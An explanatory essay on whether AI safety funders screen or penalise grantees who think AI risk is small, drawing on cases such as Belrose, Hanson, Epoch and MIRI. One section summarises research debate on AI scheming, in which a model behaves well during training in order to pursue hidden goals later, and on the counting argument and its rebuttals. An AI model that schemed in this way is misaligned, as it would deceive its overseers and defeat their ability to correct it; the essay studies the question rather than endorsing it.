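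Open Philanthropy is not known to have given Hanson a second grant. The lack of a finished book would be an ordinary reason, and he may never have asked for more. The staff may also have tired of a grantee who thought their programme premature. They had planned to ask how the assistant had worked out, how far the book had got, and whether the progress seemed "useful and/or insightful to us", but no published answers are known. The 2017 top-up shows only that the foundation was still willing to cover his costs after one year. Hanson had less to lose than most grantees, since he was a professor and the grant paid for time away from teaching.

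### Nora Belrose and the pause debate

Belrose's grant is larger and closer to the current dispute. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,642,273 over four years to EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds and studies openly available AI models, for Belrose to research interpretability (how AI models work internally) and hire people to help her. Another safety fund had earlier turned EleutherAI down.

The award dates from late 2023. On 16 September that year, Belrose (2023) had argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that a moratorium on AI research would make catastrophe more likely. She argued that researchers would have to test their safety methods on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align fairly well, and that dangerous work would move underground or to countries with looser rules.

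Belrose's most specific worry was that governments would pause AI research but let chips keep improving. Performance per dollar had doubled every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021. If that continued, AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Developers could use all that power at once when the pause ended, which might cause the sudden jump in ability that she, like Yudkowsky, considered the most dangerous kind of progress.

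Belrose also argued that a pause strict enough to work would need a world authority capable of permanent tyranny. In comments on the debate, she put the chance of tyranny at 30 to 40 percent if such an effort succeeded, and the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at only 1 to 2 percent. The second estimate is well below the figure that Yudkowsky attributes to Open Philanthropy and considers complacent. Opposing a pause is a weaker position than wanting faster AI development, but it put her at odds with the many safety donors who favour a pause.

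Open Philanthropy's staff could easily have read all this before they approved the grant, since the essay was on the Effective Altruism Forum. The head of EleutherAI later recalled the application as pleasant and very easy, with about half an hour spent discussing the group's research, another half-hour on its plans, and the funder's staff already excited. The recollection includes no questions about Belrose's opinions. Grantees have reasons to speak kindly of their funders, but the account is consistent with safety funders caring less about researchers' forecasts when they fund experimental work. People who think AI is very dangerous want to understand how models work internally at least as much as Belrose does.

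### "AI is easy to control"

Belrose and Quintin Pope published *AI is easy to control* at the end of November 2023, around the time of the award. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about one percent and called it "a tail risk worth considering". Their main argument, which Belrose had introduced in September, was about the difference between a brain and a neural network.

Belrose argues that if crude methods work passably on children, far more precise ones should work better on neural networks. Parents can see a child's behaviour but almost nothing of what goes on in the child's brain, which they can change only indirectly, through example, reward and punishment. The developers of a neural network can read and change every number inside it, which makes gradient descent possible. Belrose calls such systems "white boxes".

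Belrose then applies this to an AI that secretly plans to kill people. The plan would have to be encoded in the network's weights, and since it would do nothing to improve the score, gradient descent would tend to repurpose those weights for something that did. She also points to the brain's innate reward system, which reliably gives people empathy and parental feeling although its signals are simple enough for genes to specify. Developers already use far more elaborate reward signals. She and Pope add that human values cannot be very complicated, because children learn them within a few years, and that each generation of controllable AI could help people control the next.

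Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns the way a brain does, responded in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He thought people should stop using the phrase "white box" because it confuses being able to inspect a model with being able to understand it. Developers can inspect and adjust every number in a language model, but satisfactorily explaining why it produced the word "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades of work. An aircraft's designers, by contrast, can usually explain its odd behaviour quickly.

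His more serious objection was that Belrose and Pope had treated the properties of current language models as evidence about whatever powerful AI comes later. Some researchers are trying to build systems that keep learning as they act. Developers could not rerun an experiment on such a system under identical conditions, because everything it did would change it. People also keep learning as they act, and a person can hold a secret wish for years without the brain erasing it. Belrose denied that her argument depended on language models. She said it would hold for any system that developers align by adjusting its internals directly. Even if developers could only give a system instructions, she said, they would still be better off than with humans because they could run many controlled experiments.

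That reply answers part of the objection, but not Byrnes's other complaint, that even if an easy method of control exists, somebody may not use it. A company chasing profits or a government at war might deliberately build a system that pursues some result relentlessly, and others might do it out of curiosity. Belrose's September estimate of 1 to 2 percent covered only technical failure. The essay's one percent covered extinction from AI generally, including through recklessness, competition and malice, and arguments about gradient descent have very little bearing on those. Byrnes did not think anyone could look carefully at the whole problem and arrive at an estimate as low as one percent.

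### The counting argument for scheming

On 27 February 2024, after the award, Belrose and Pope (2024) published *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which criticised the reasoning in a report on scheming by Joe Carlsmith. Scheming is when an AI behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, which was funding Belrose.

The argument they attacked is that training will probably produce a schemer unless something favours honesty, because there are many more possible schemers than possible honest systems. On this view, a sincerely helpful AI must have a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could want almost anything, because behaving well until training ends is a good way to get whatever it wants.

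Belrose and Pope answered with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of such numbers. The number of ways to assign answers to all of them while getting the 992 examples right has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of those ways give nonsense on new sums. The network learned to add pairs it had not seen, although counting possibilities would lead us to expect it to memorise its examples and fail at everything else. Other researchers have deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their examples and no better than chance elsewhere, which shows that such networks exist even though ordinary training avoids them.

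Belrose and Pope argued that the counting argument wrongly assumes that every possibility is equally likely unless there is a reason to think otherwise, which philosophers call the principle of indifference. The probabilities this principle gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If the only two options are that something happens and that it doesn't, anything has a 50 percent chance. Belrose and Pope also rejected the idea that an AI has a separate "slot" for its goal, into which training might put anything. They thought that goals are mostly a way for observers to summarise behaviour. Belrose later explained that this second objection was a fallback, since the counting argument fails without the principle of indifference, whatever goals turn out to be. Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously was "perhaps 0.1% or less".

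The best reply to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, in a comment apparently by Byrnes again, was that the post had refuted a careless kind of counting. Many different settings of a network's parameters produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviour corresponds to far more settings than complicated behaviour. Counting settings should therefore lead us to expect a network to learn addition, so the parallel argument fails. The same method may still favour schemers, because "pursue some goal and behave well in training" is a short description that leaves the goal open, and so can come true in more ways than "be helpful", which has to specify the goal.

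The critic allowed that deception takes extra computation, because a deceiver has to track both the truth and the false story, and that this counts somewhat against scheming. Another reader defended part of the essay with a video-game experiment. An AI had learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. When its trainers moved the coin in a few percent of training rounds, it learned to go for the coin, although countless stranger rules would also have fit those rounds.

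Belrose and Pope showed that counting possible goals proves nothing until someone says how training weights them. But refuting an argument for scheming leaves open how likely scheming is, and to support their figure of 0.1 percent they needed evidence that training actively disfavours schemers. They offered a few brief points of this kind, for example that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when the input changes a little, while a schemer must switch its behaviour abruptly on a subtle cue. They promised a fuller treatment later. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post on the same forum, took up the argument again in May 2026.

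Carlsmith had commented on a draft. When the essay came out, he wrote that he was very excited to see people push back and that arguments about scheming had received far too little direct attention. His reply shows no sign of resentment, though he was one employee and, as far as anyone knows, did not decide on Belrose's funding.

### Belrose's grant in 2026

Almost three years later, in early December 2026, EleutherAI's *Staff* page still listed Belrose as head of interpretability, with two researchers on her team, David Johnston and Gonçalo Paulo. Their research subjects include how a model's internals develop during training and how to make openly released models safe.

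No funder is known to have taken back any of the grant, but nobody has tested whether it would be renewed. The funder's published term is four years from late 2023, so the grant would end in late 2027. The head of EleutherAI once described it as a three-year award, which would end about now, but the published term is probably the better guide.

A grant that long also protects its holder. Belrose could attack a report by one of her funder's staff a few months after the award, knowing that the funder could not penalise her before 2027 without cancelling an existing commitment. Her case is therefore strong evidence that an openly sceptical researcher can get a large safety grant, but much weaker evidence of what happens when she asks for another.

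### Prizes for reassuring arguments

Pope had also received money from Open Philanthropy, though a smaller amount. In March 2023 the foundation opened a contest for essays that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries. Pope won one of two $50,000 first prizes for arguing that human evolution is no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly grow and its good behaviour does not keep up. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu later made a similar point about evolution while at Mechanize.

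David Wheaton won $37,500 for *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. Michael Cohen won $25,000 for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably existentially safe. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared the other first prize for an essay arguing that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI within thirty years. None of the six winning titles suggests that the danger is greater than the funder thought. The prizes totalled $225,000 (Open Philanthropy, *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, 2023), somewhat less than Open Philanthropy had paid Hanson.

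Each winner had written the argument before receiving the money, so the prizes count against the idea that safety funders pay only for work that raises alarm. A prize is also a one-time payment for a finished essay, with no commitment to support its author. The judges said they did not endorse every conclusion and liked some entries because they argued clearly for views the judges thought wrong. Before the results, Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, wrote that he was worried about groupthink, expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview, and feared that judges might miss an excellent point argued in an unfamiliar style. Opening the contest to anyone only partly removes this unintended screening.

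A separate $75,000 prize went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which experienced forecasters gave much lower odds of an AI catastrophe than AI specialists did. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament, but in December 2022, two months after it ended, the foundation had recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's later research.

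The institute reports other people's forecasts and takes no position of its own on AI risk, so it is not a sceptical grantee in the sense that Hanson and Belrose are. Unlike in their cases, though, the grantee published a result that the funder found uncomfortable, and within a year the funder gave it more money and explained why. The prize was small beside the $6.3 million in grants, which still had more than two years to run. Those grants were due to end around December 2025, and a renewal then would be a much better test of the funder's response than the prize.

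## Refusals, withdrawals and what funders say about disagreement

Epoch, Hanson and Belrose all received money. Some people whom funders turned down or dropped have also described what happened, and the funders have sometimes replied. Hardly any of these disputes involve someone who thought AI was safe. Most complaints come from people who were more worried about AI than Open Philanthropy was, or who had other interests that its main donor did not want to be associated with.

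### "Fine and normal" to disagree

In November 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's head of AI governance, answered its critics in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024). He called it "fine and normal" for grantees to disagree with the funder. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who rejected fundamental premises of its work on global catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed such a risk.

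If he is right, Open Philanthropy cannot have screened strictly for opinions. But he linked to a single example and published no list. His "hundreds" includes anyone who rejected any of the basic premises, including those behind the work on pandemics, so the number who doubted AI risk may be much smaller. He also counted people rather than grants, so the total could include students on scholarships and junior staff at large institutes, whose opinions the foundation had no reason to ask about.

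Staff can also misremember whom they have funded. Muehlhauser had said that grantees often criticised the leading AI companies, and when readers doubted this, he posted some examples that a colleague had collected. A reader noticed that two of the critics were journalists at Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, and that Future Perfect had never listed Open Philanthropy as a funder. Muehlhauser, writing again as lukeprog, admitted the mistake. These two errors don't discredit his claim about hundreds of people, but they are a good reason to want those people's names.

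Open Philanthropy had a practical reason to tolerate dissent. Muehlhauser wrote that its staff were very unsure how large the risk was and which dangers mattered most, so they had paid mostly for training people and for basic research such as Epoch's, and much less for campaigns for particular measures. Some of their grantees argued for nearly opposite policies. Schukraft, who ran the essay contest, mentioned another project in which he and others worked directly with people who disagreed with them about AI risk.

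Open Philanthropy's written policy committed it to less than Muehlhauser had promised. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* says the foundation would support governance work that might improve the outcome of transformative AI, whether or not concern about such AI had motivated the work. An expert on chip exports who has never thought about extinction could qualify. Someone who argues that the concern is mistaken has less assurance of support, because staff would have to believe that making this argument improved the outcome.

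Some funders' staff tried not to influence grantees at all. One of them refused to give an opinion to a former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, who found this frustrating and protested that people at the centre were far too opinionated to copy a funder. Another participant in the same discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, recalled a different reason for secrecy. At a confidential event in 2018, roughly two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with, or treated as senior advisers on AI, said they wanted to take seriously the possibility that powerful AI would come soon. They asked their listeners to keep this quiet because they feared that others would conclude that AI was worth getting into without also concluding that it was dangerous.

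If both memories are right, grantees could not easily learn what people around the foundation privately thought. A grantee who wanted to please the foundation had only its published reports to go by, and would have leaned towards reassuring conclusions about risk.

### What the donor would not pay for

Muehlhauser was speaking for the staff, who only recommend grants. Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, focused on this in his reply. He agreed that Open Philanthropy would happily work with people who criticised it, but thought this was much less true of Good Ventures. His best guess was that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz could easily affect whether a grant went through, and that criticising Open Philanthropy would also hurt, though far less.

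Habryka named nobody who had lost a grant this way, and he had his own grievance, because Good Ventures had stopped funding Lightcone. His warning is also about criticizing the donor, Moskovitz, and a grantee could argue that AI is harmless without criticizing him.

The two men also disagreed about how much the donor's tastes mattered. Habryka thought that Good Ventures supplied at least 95 percent of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team, and linked to a project with several funders. Outside donors were putting about $20 million a year into that project, and Habryka credited Open Philanthropy with half of it. He compared that $10 million with the roughly $600 million a year that came from Good Ventures. It would take three such projects every year to bring Good Ventures' share down to 95 percent.

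Combining Habryka's $600 million with Coefficient Giving's later figure for other donors' gifts in 2024 puts Good Ventures' share at about 86 percent, although Habryka would have discounted gifts that those donors would have made anyway. Applicants whom Good Ventures disliked had few good alternatives. Open Philanthropy told them that it advised twenty or more other donors on these risks, but that each gave far less and typically wanted to fund only a narrow subset of what it recommended.

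Donors almost never reject a recommended grant, but in 2024 one donor, Good Ventures, announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", worth less than 5 percent of its annual giving and less than 10 percent of any one programme. By default, it would also not enter new causes in the near term. Its leaders explained that working in so many fields had stretched them too thin, and that they wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" on. They stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision and that it did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. After that, staff had little reason to recommend grants in those fields to Good Ventures.

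The announcement did not list the fields. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, named research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration as one new field that Good Ventures would not enter. People in the discussion that followed added wild animal and invertebrate welfare, and community-building among rationalists, the circle around LessWrong that tries to improve human reasoning.

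Moskovitz joined that discussion and explained himself at length. He has since deleted his account, and his comments now appear as anonymous, according to the notes for a 2025 podcast episode, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, but others in the discussion addressed him by name. He objected when they reduced everything to public relations, and said that energy, attention, stress and political influence were all scarcer than money. But reputation was clearly one of his concerns. He thought that work on digital minds encouraged the public to associate AI safety with conscious machines, as in the Terminator films. He complained that people in San Francisco blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. He had not voted for Boudin, but Good Ventures had once paid for unrelated work by a group that later backed him. He was also tired of finding that he had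 paid to give a platform to someone he loathed.

The new funding restrictions excluded Lightcone. According to Lightcone's account, quoted in Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Good Ventures would accept no more recommendations to fund Lightcone, and Open Philanthropy could not use Good Ventures' money for projects that did almost any "rationality community building", even if this was a small part of their work and the rest deserved support on other grounds. Habryka called this a blacklist. Moskovitz replied that he had first tried to be more precise, but that his impressions of grants when he made them had not predicted well enough which ones he would regret.

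The exits show that the largest safety donor will drop grantees for reasons other than the quality of their work, as Good Ventures said. That makes the accusation more believable in general, since the donor could drop sceptics in the same way. But the rationalists it dropped were among the most alarmed people in the field, and Moskovitz did not give their views on AI risk as a reason. None of the grantees he was discussing had argued that the danger was small.

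The exits may also have made people more careful about what they said. Habryka told Moskovitz that Moskovitz's decisions had discouraged people at Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz publicly accepted that there had been a chilling effect, which he said he had not intended and would try to mitigate. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures would again consider grants on digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of conservative AI policy work and some futurism.

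### Conservative policy groups

Habryka had also claimed that Open Philanthropy would fund nothing "even slightly right of center" in policy, and attributed this to Moskovitz's activity in the Democratic Party. Muehlhauser wrote in his November statement that staff regularly recommended right-of-centre opportunities "to several funders". A reader asked why this sentence did not mention Good Ventures. Five days later Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI, though he called the boundaries fuzzy and far from what Habryka had described. Habryka complained that most readers of the original statement would have assumed there was no such limit, and he was probably right.

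Muehlhauser thought the limit did little harm. Other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for conservative groups working on AI risk, and after years of searching his team had found only a few that met its standard. Good Ventures also paid for plenty of work that reached Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowships, which place experts in government. Habryka answered that the team had not met most of the people who could do such work, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

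A limit like this could easily affect people who want faster AI development. Much of the recent enthusiasm for acceleration in American politics has come from the right, including from Sacks, and a free-market think tank that opposed AI regulation might run into the limit whatever it thought about extinction risk. The groups that Muehlhauser and Habryka were arguing about, by contrast, wanted to reduce the risk from AI and to work with conservatives on it.

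### Why EleutherAI was refused

The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker separate from Open Philanthropy, did refuse one application because it worried about speeding up AI. The application came from EleutherAI, some time before Belrose got her grant to work there. One of the people who handled it later explained that it looked mostly like capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. The fund told the applicant that it would be quite interested in paying some of the same people to work on alignment.

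The fund based this decision on what the work would do. A fund that wants AI to be safer has an ordinary reason to refuse research that makes AI more capable, even from an applicant who is very afraid of AI. Its offer to consider other work by the same people suggests that it had no objection to them or their opinions.

According to the same account, the reason changed as it spread, and the applicant told people around EleutherAI that Open Philanthropy had refused the money because it disliked "pre-paradigmatic" alignment research, meaning research in a field that has not yet settled on its basic methods. Open Philanthropy had never evaluated the application, though one of its employees had helped to assess it as a member of the other fund. This is only one side's memory of the episode, but it supports Muehlhauser's remark that most guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy refused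 something were wrong.

Refusals often have more ordinary causes than disagreement. Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, said a shortage of people able to assess grants had held back spending in his area for a year or two. He also said that when he and his colleagues looked for projects they had missed, they found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to fund. Muehlhauser later listed reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving admires may still be short of money. It may want to diversify its donors, it may have discovered new needs soon after a grant, or it may be waiting for staff to review it.

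Coefficient Giving admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more valuable, and said it was glad that an independent fund had funded some of that research in the meantime. If Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, turned down a sceptical researcher in those years, the researcher might not have known whether the reason was their views or the funder's lack of staff.

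### The grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the research, and it published its reasons for not giving more. Its staff were not convinced that MIRI's approach was better than others, and they found the technical quality of the research hard to judge. They also worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than they intended, because they had made few other grants in the field.

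A year later they renewed the grant at $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. They changed their minds mainly because a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation had written a review praising MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Their advisers' arguments still left them sceptical on balance, but they now thought MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. They had also made several more grants, so a larger one would stand out less.

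Concern about appearances therefore reduced funding for MIRI, the most pessimistic grantee, for at least a year. The foundation did not list MIRI's pessimism among its reasons for caution, and its staff counted "value alignment with us" in MIRI's favour. But MIRI's renewal was worth $1.25 million a year, and the foundation gave eight times as much to OpenAI, which was trying to build the technology that MIRI feared.

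One person in the later argument with Yudkowsky had heard that Open Philanthropy's staff asked academics about MIRI, were told that its researchers were cranks, and decided that the association would damage the foundation's credibility. The rumour partly fits the foundation's published worry about endorsement. It fits the renewal less well, since a foundation mainly afraid of embarrassment would not have offered to pay half of MIRI's costs.

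### Yudkowsky's claim and the replies

Yudkowsky thinks the foundation's mild beliefs about AI influenced far more than MIRI's budget. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, posted on 20 December 2025, he asked whether anyone who expected AI sooner or thought ruin more likely had real power over a substantial amount of money before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Failing that, he asked whether the foundation had ever put its reputation behind such views. He did not want examples of staff discussing darker views among themselves or inviting dissenters to their parties.

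He compared Open Philanthropy to a passenger in an expensive suit on a sinking ship. Just as people start listening to someone shouting about lifeboats, the man in the suit announces that, by his expert analysis, the ship has a 10 percent chance of sinking as early as next week. The man may believe he is helping, but he makes the person shouting look hysterical.

A participant who knew the foundation's staff replied that Yudkowsky had confused how likely the staff thought a scenario was with how much it guided their spending. In 2016 Karnofsky had written that he saw a more than 10 percent chance of human-level AI arriving before 2036, and that this belief was important to how highly he ranked the cause. Staff aimed most of their safety money at the scenarios in which AI came soon and was hard to control, which many of them also thought were the easiest to influence. The participant thought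 their grants would have looked very different if they had chosen them on the assumption that AI was over thirty years away and the risk was under 10 percent.

The former Berkeley researcher considered a more cynical theory, that Open Philanthropy had withheld its alarming findings. Tom Davidson's report for the foundation implied shorter timelines than Cotra's, and it came out only two months after ChatGPT had made such forecasts respectable. The researcher pointed out that reports like Davidson's took more than a year of work, followed by slow expert review. If Open Philanthropy were as slow and bureaucratic as the theory assumes, it could hardly have noticed the change in mood, then revised and published a suppressed report, all within two months.

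Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He argued that funders who say they mostly expect AI to be distant and survivable, but would like some papers just in case, tend to get papers that do more harm than good. He attributed this partly to funders choosing researchers who write such papers and partly to researchers knowing "where their bread is buttered", without claiming to know the proportions. As an example, he described a funder that hires self-described superforecasters, who tell it that AI has a 1 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, but the forecasters' mistake doesn't show that they were trying to please anyone. Many people with no funder to please were just as surprised.

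Muehlhauser himself may come closest to the counterexample Yudkowsky wanted. He wrote that since 2010 he had believed, based on his own reasoning, that building superintelligence under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. When he gave some weight to other people's opinions, he was less certain and had not always thought it probable. He was already directing governance grants before ChatGPT. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that holding a pessimistic view in private is different from spending money because of it, and Muehlhauser stated his view after the fact.

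MIRI's grant history slightly supports Yudkowsky's complaint. Open Philanthropy funded MIRI for years while doubting its research, and it did not let MIRI's beliefs guide the rest of its spending. That is close to what he objects to, a foundation that tolerates dissent but gives it no power. If he is right, the grantees with the most reason to soften their opinions before 2022 were those most worried about AI risk.

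### Advocates of a pause

People who want AI companies to stop make a similar complaint, with fewer documents to support it. One LessWrong writer accused Open Philanthropy of being reluctant to fund anyone trying to stop companies the writer described as hastening human extinction. The writer suspected that its employees' friendships at Anthropic and Moskovitz's investment there contributed to this reluctance. Someone else, imagining a new fund for everything Open Philanthropy avoided, included PauseAI-style activism.

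A more moderate critic accepted some political caution but thought the foundation had overdone it. The critic had seen it try to block or restrain several efforts to explain the danger to policymakers in plain terms, apparently because it thought the messengers too inexperienced. The critic agreed that inexperience was a real problem, since people who understood advanced AI often knew little about policy, and people who knew policy had often only just started thinking about AI. Some of the gatekeeping may have prevented harm, and it had become less severe over time.

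Muehlhauser wrote that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should make their arguments "loudly and repeatedly", and that a lack of political will was the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk. But he thought most of the concrete progress had come from dozens of people who worked behind the scenes for years on things such as government testing institutes and chip export controls. A funder who believes this will naturally prefer specialists to protesters. Habryka tentatively guessed that the quiet work had done more harm than good, and he thought the export controls had helped to drive an arms race between America and China.

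None of these critics produced a rejected application that gave a reason. They are probably right that Open Philanthropy seldom paid for campaigns to halt AI, since its staff preferred training and research to advocacy for particular measures such as a pause. The same preference would count against a group that campaigned to speed AI up. The complaint also fits Tallinn badly, since he wants limits on AI's speed.

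### Whether sceptics have paid a price

No one in these disputes lost money for saying that the danger was small. Concerns about reputation led Lightcone's largest donor to stop funding it and held down MIRI's first grant, and some conservative groups went without Good Ventures funding for political reasons. EleutherAI had an application rejected because of the possible effects of its research. The pause campaigners who say they go unfunded also lacked experience or used tactics that the funders' staff thought unhelpful, so it is harder to blame their alarm about AI alone.

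Sceptics may not use the forums where people make such complaints. Most of these arguments took place on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, which are full of people who worry about AI, and an economist rejected by a safety funder would be unlikely to complain there.

The sceptics who do post there mostly describe social pressure, but they disagree about how strong it is. One wrote that people in effective altruism face "massive social pressure" to take the danger seriously, so someone who privately thought it nonsense would make a diplomatic statement about uncertainty instead. Another had not felt much pressure, despite being willing to accept a noticeably higher risk of catastrophe for faster progress and not thinking that humans needed to stay in control of the future. This writer said that other people had largely ignored these arguments but had not done much to malign or censor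 them. A third participant suggested that sceptics tone down their views among effective altruists, while believers do so everywhere else.

Some academics worry about the consequences of disagreeing with funders. After about twenty reviewers and 28 drafts, two scholars who criticised the methods of existential risk research wrote that academics should never have to fear for their careers because they might disagree with funders. They probably would not have written this if nobody had been afraid, but it is not evidence that a funder had punished anyone.

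Habryka has made the broadest claim about who is excluded. In 2024 he named thirteen people who had helped to shape the field and, as far as he could tell, could no longer get Open Philanthropy funding for the work they thought most important. The list included Hanson, but also Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Carlsmith, who had written his report on power-seeking AI while at Open Philanthropy. Most of the others were worried about AI, so Hanson's scepticism is unlikely to be the reason he was listed. Habryka called the list speculative and acknowledged that the foundation had funded nearly everyone on it, directly or indirectly, in 2022.

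Some of his guesses now look wrong. He thought Redwood Research probably could not get Open Philanthropy's money if it tried, though he was quite uncertain. He also doubted FAR.AI could get more for the shared offices it ran. By late 2026 Coefficient Giving had awarded each organisation tens of millions of dollars. But Good Ventures had loosened its limits in the meantime and the budget had grown enormously, so he may have been right about 2024.

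## How much the cases can prove

Habryka's list of excluded people was guesswork, and the documented cases are few enough to fit in one table. The table covers only grantees who held a low-risk view or turned to accelerating AI development. Its last column gives the best alternative to the obvious reading of each case, which is that a funder who keeps supporting a grantee tolerates dissent and one who stops is punishing it.

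| Grantee | View when first funded | When the divergence became public | What the funder did next | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, under Jaime Sevilla | Wanted evidence about AI risk | January to April 2025 | Gave $8.5 million in April 2025 and $26.1 million in 2026 | The funder needs the data, and the Mechanize founders had left |
| Founders of Mechanize | Mixed; Barnett openly rejected MIRI's arguments while at Epoch | By April 2025 | Nothing; the company never took safety money | There was no decision to explain |
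| OpenAI | Leaders worried about risk while building advanced AI | 2019, when it created a for-profit company | No later grant is known | OpenAI no longer needed the money |
| Robin Hanson | Doubted a sudden takeover by AI | Before the award in June 2016 | Added $12,910 in 2017; no later grant is known | The planned book is not known to have appeared |
| Nora Belrose | Put the risk from technical failure at 1 to 2 percent | September 2023, before the award | Has let the four-year grant run | Worried funders want interpretability research too |
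| Quintin Pope | Rejected a standard argument for alarm | Before the prize | Paid one $50,000 prize in 2023 | A prize involves no renewal |

Only Epoch's case properly tests for retaliation, because it is the only one in which a grantee's leader dissented in public and then came up for a renewal that outsiders know about. The cases of Hanson, Belrose and Pope are evidence about screening instead.

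Some of the rival explanations rest on the funder's published reasons, which the grantees saw before publication. Hanson reviewed the page about his grant, according to Open Philanthropy's *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*, and OpenAI's staff reviewed theirs, according to Open Philanthropy (2017). Both pages contain real reservations about the projects, but if the funder's staff had found a grantee's opinions irritating, they probably would not have said so there.

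### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose every funder is either punishing or neutral, and that a punishing funder renews a public dissenter's grant 20 percent of the time, while a neutral one does so 80 percent of the time. A single renewal is then four times as likely if the funder is neutral. The renewal rates are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

How much this evidence should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. Someone who thought the two kinds of funder equally likely should now be 80 percent confident that this one is neutral. A critic who thought neutrality only 10 percent likely should now put it at about 31 percent, and can reasonably stay suspicious.

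Coefficient Giving's three awards to Epoch in 2026 are closer to one piece of evidence than to three, because the same funder gave to the same institute, presumably for much the same reasons. Multiplying together a factor of four for each award, to get odds of 64 to one, would be legitimate only if the three decisions were independent.

The fourfold ratio also assumes that a renewal would normally follow. Hanson's grant paid for a project with a planned end. Suppose that a neutral funder gives no second grant after 90 percent of such projects, and a punishing one gives none after 95 percent. The lack of a second grant is then almost no evidence of punishment. Refusals of first applications are nearly as weak as evidence. Muehlhauser has written that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of opportunities it came across, for a wide variety of reasons, so even a neutral funder would have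 refused most sceptics.

Now suppose the funder is biased only in whom it chooses. It admits only people who are alarmed about AI, but then treats all its grantees alike. It would renew a grantee who changed sides 80 percent of the time, as a neutral funder would. The ratio is one to one, so we learn nothing about the bias from a renewal, however large the bias is.

First grants to known sceptics are the right evidence about screening, but one or two of them prove little. Manifund counts 226 AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025. If an open-minded funder gave a tenth of that number to known sceptics, and a funder that leaned towards agreement gave them a fiftieth, even the leaning funder would have a 99 percent chance of funding at least one sceptic in a year. Belrose's grant therefore rules out a funder that never funds sceptics, but it is almost equally likely under the other two.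 Those two would differ in their yearly totals, with about 23 grants to sceptics from the open-minded funder and four or five from the leaning one.

### Who is missing

Everyone in the table is well known, at least among people who argue about AI, and how they came to notice affects how much their cases can prove. Epoch drew attention because of the quarrel over Mechanize, which broke out before anyone knew what the funder would do in 2026, so the later renewals are still useful evidence. The grants to Belrose and Hanson are on record because the funder publishes the awards it makes, whereas a quiet refusal would probably have left no trace.

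The two funders are harder to tell apart when only renewals are visible. If 30 grantees dissent, the punishing funder in the example renews 6 and the neutral one renews 24. A researcher who searches the grant database for renewed dissenters will find some in either case, all of whom kept their funding. The researcher would also need to know that 30 people had dissented, which the database does not record.

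Grantees who disagree with their funder also choose whether to say so. If they judge the funder correctly, those who speak are mostly the ones it would have renewed anyway, so a funder willing to punish half its grantees for dissent could have no record of doing so. Hanson had a professorship to rely on, and the Mechanize founders had a company when they published their longest argument against the case for alarm. Sevilla is the exception, because his institute depended almost entirely on the funder he disagreed with.

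That kind of dependence dates back to at least 2017, when Open Philanthropy admitted that it was less comfortable with its share of other AI safety grantees' budgets than with its share of OpenAI's. The small safety groups had more to lose than OpenAI did by annoying Open Philanthropy.

Some sceptics never apply for grants. For example, an economist who thinks the danger is exaggerated may ignore a programme called "potential risks from advanced AI". No funder has rejected this economist, yet the grantees end up more worried about AI than economists in general. This is a selection effect, a pattern that arises from who applied or who was chosen, without anyone changing a conclusion for money. It can still mislead a legislator who takes the grantees for a fair sample of experts.

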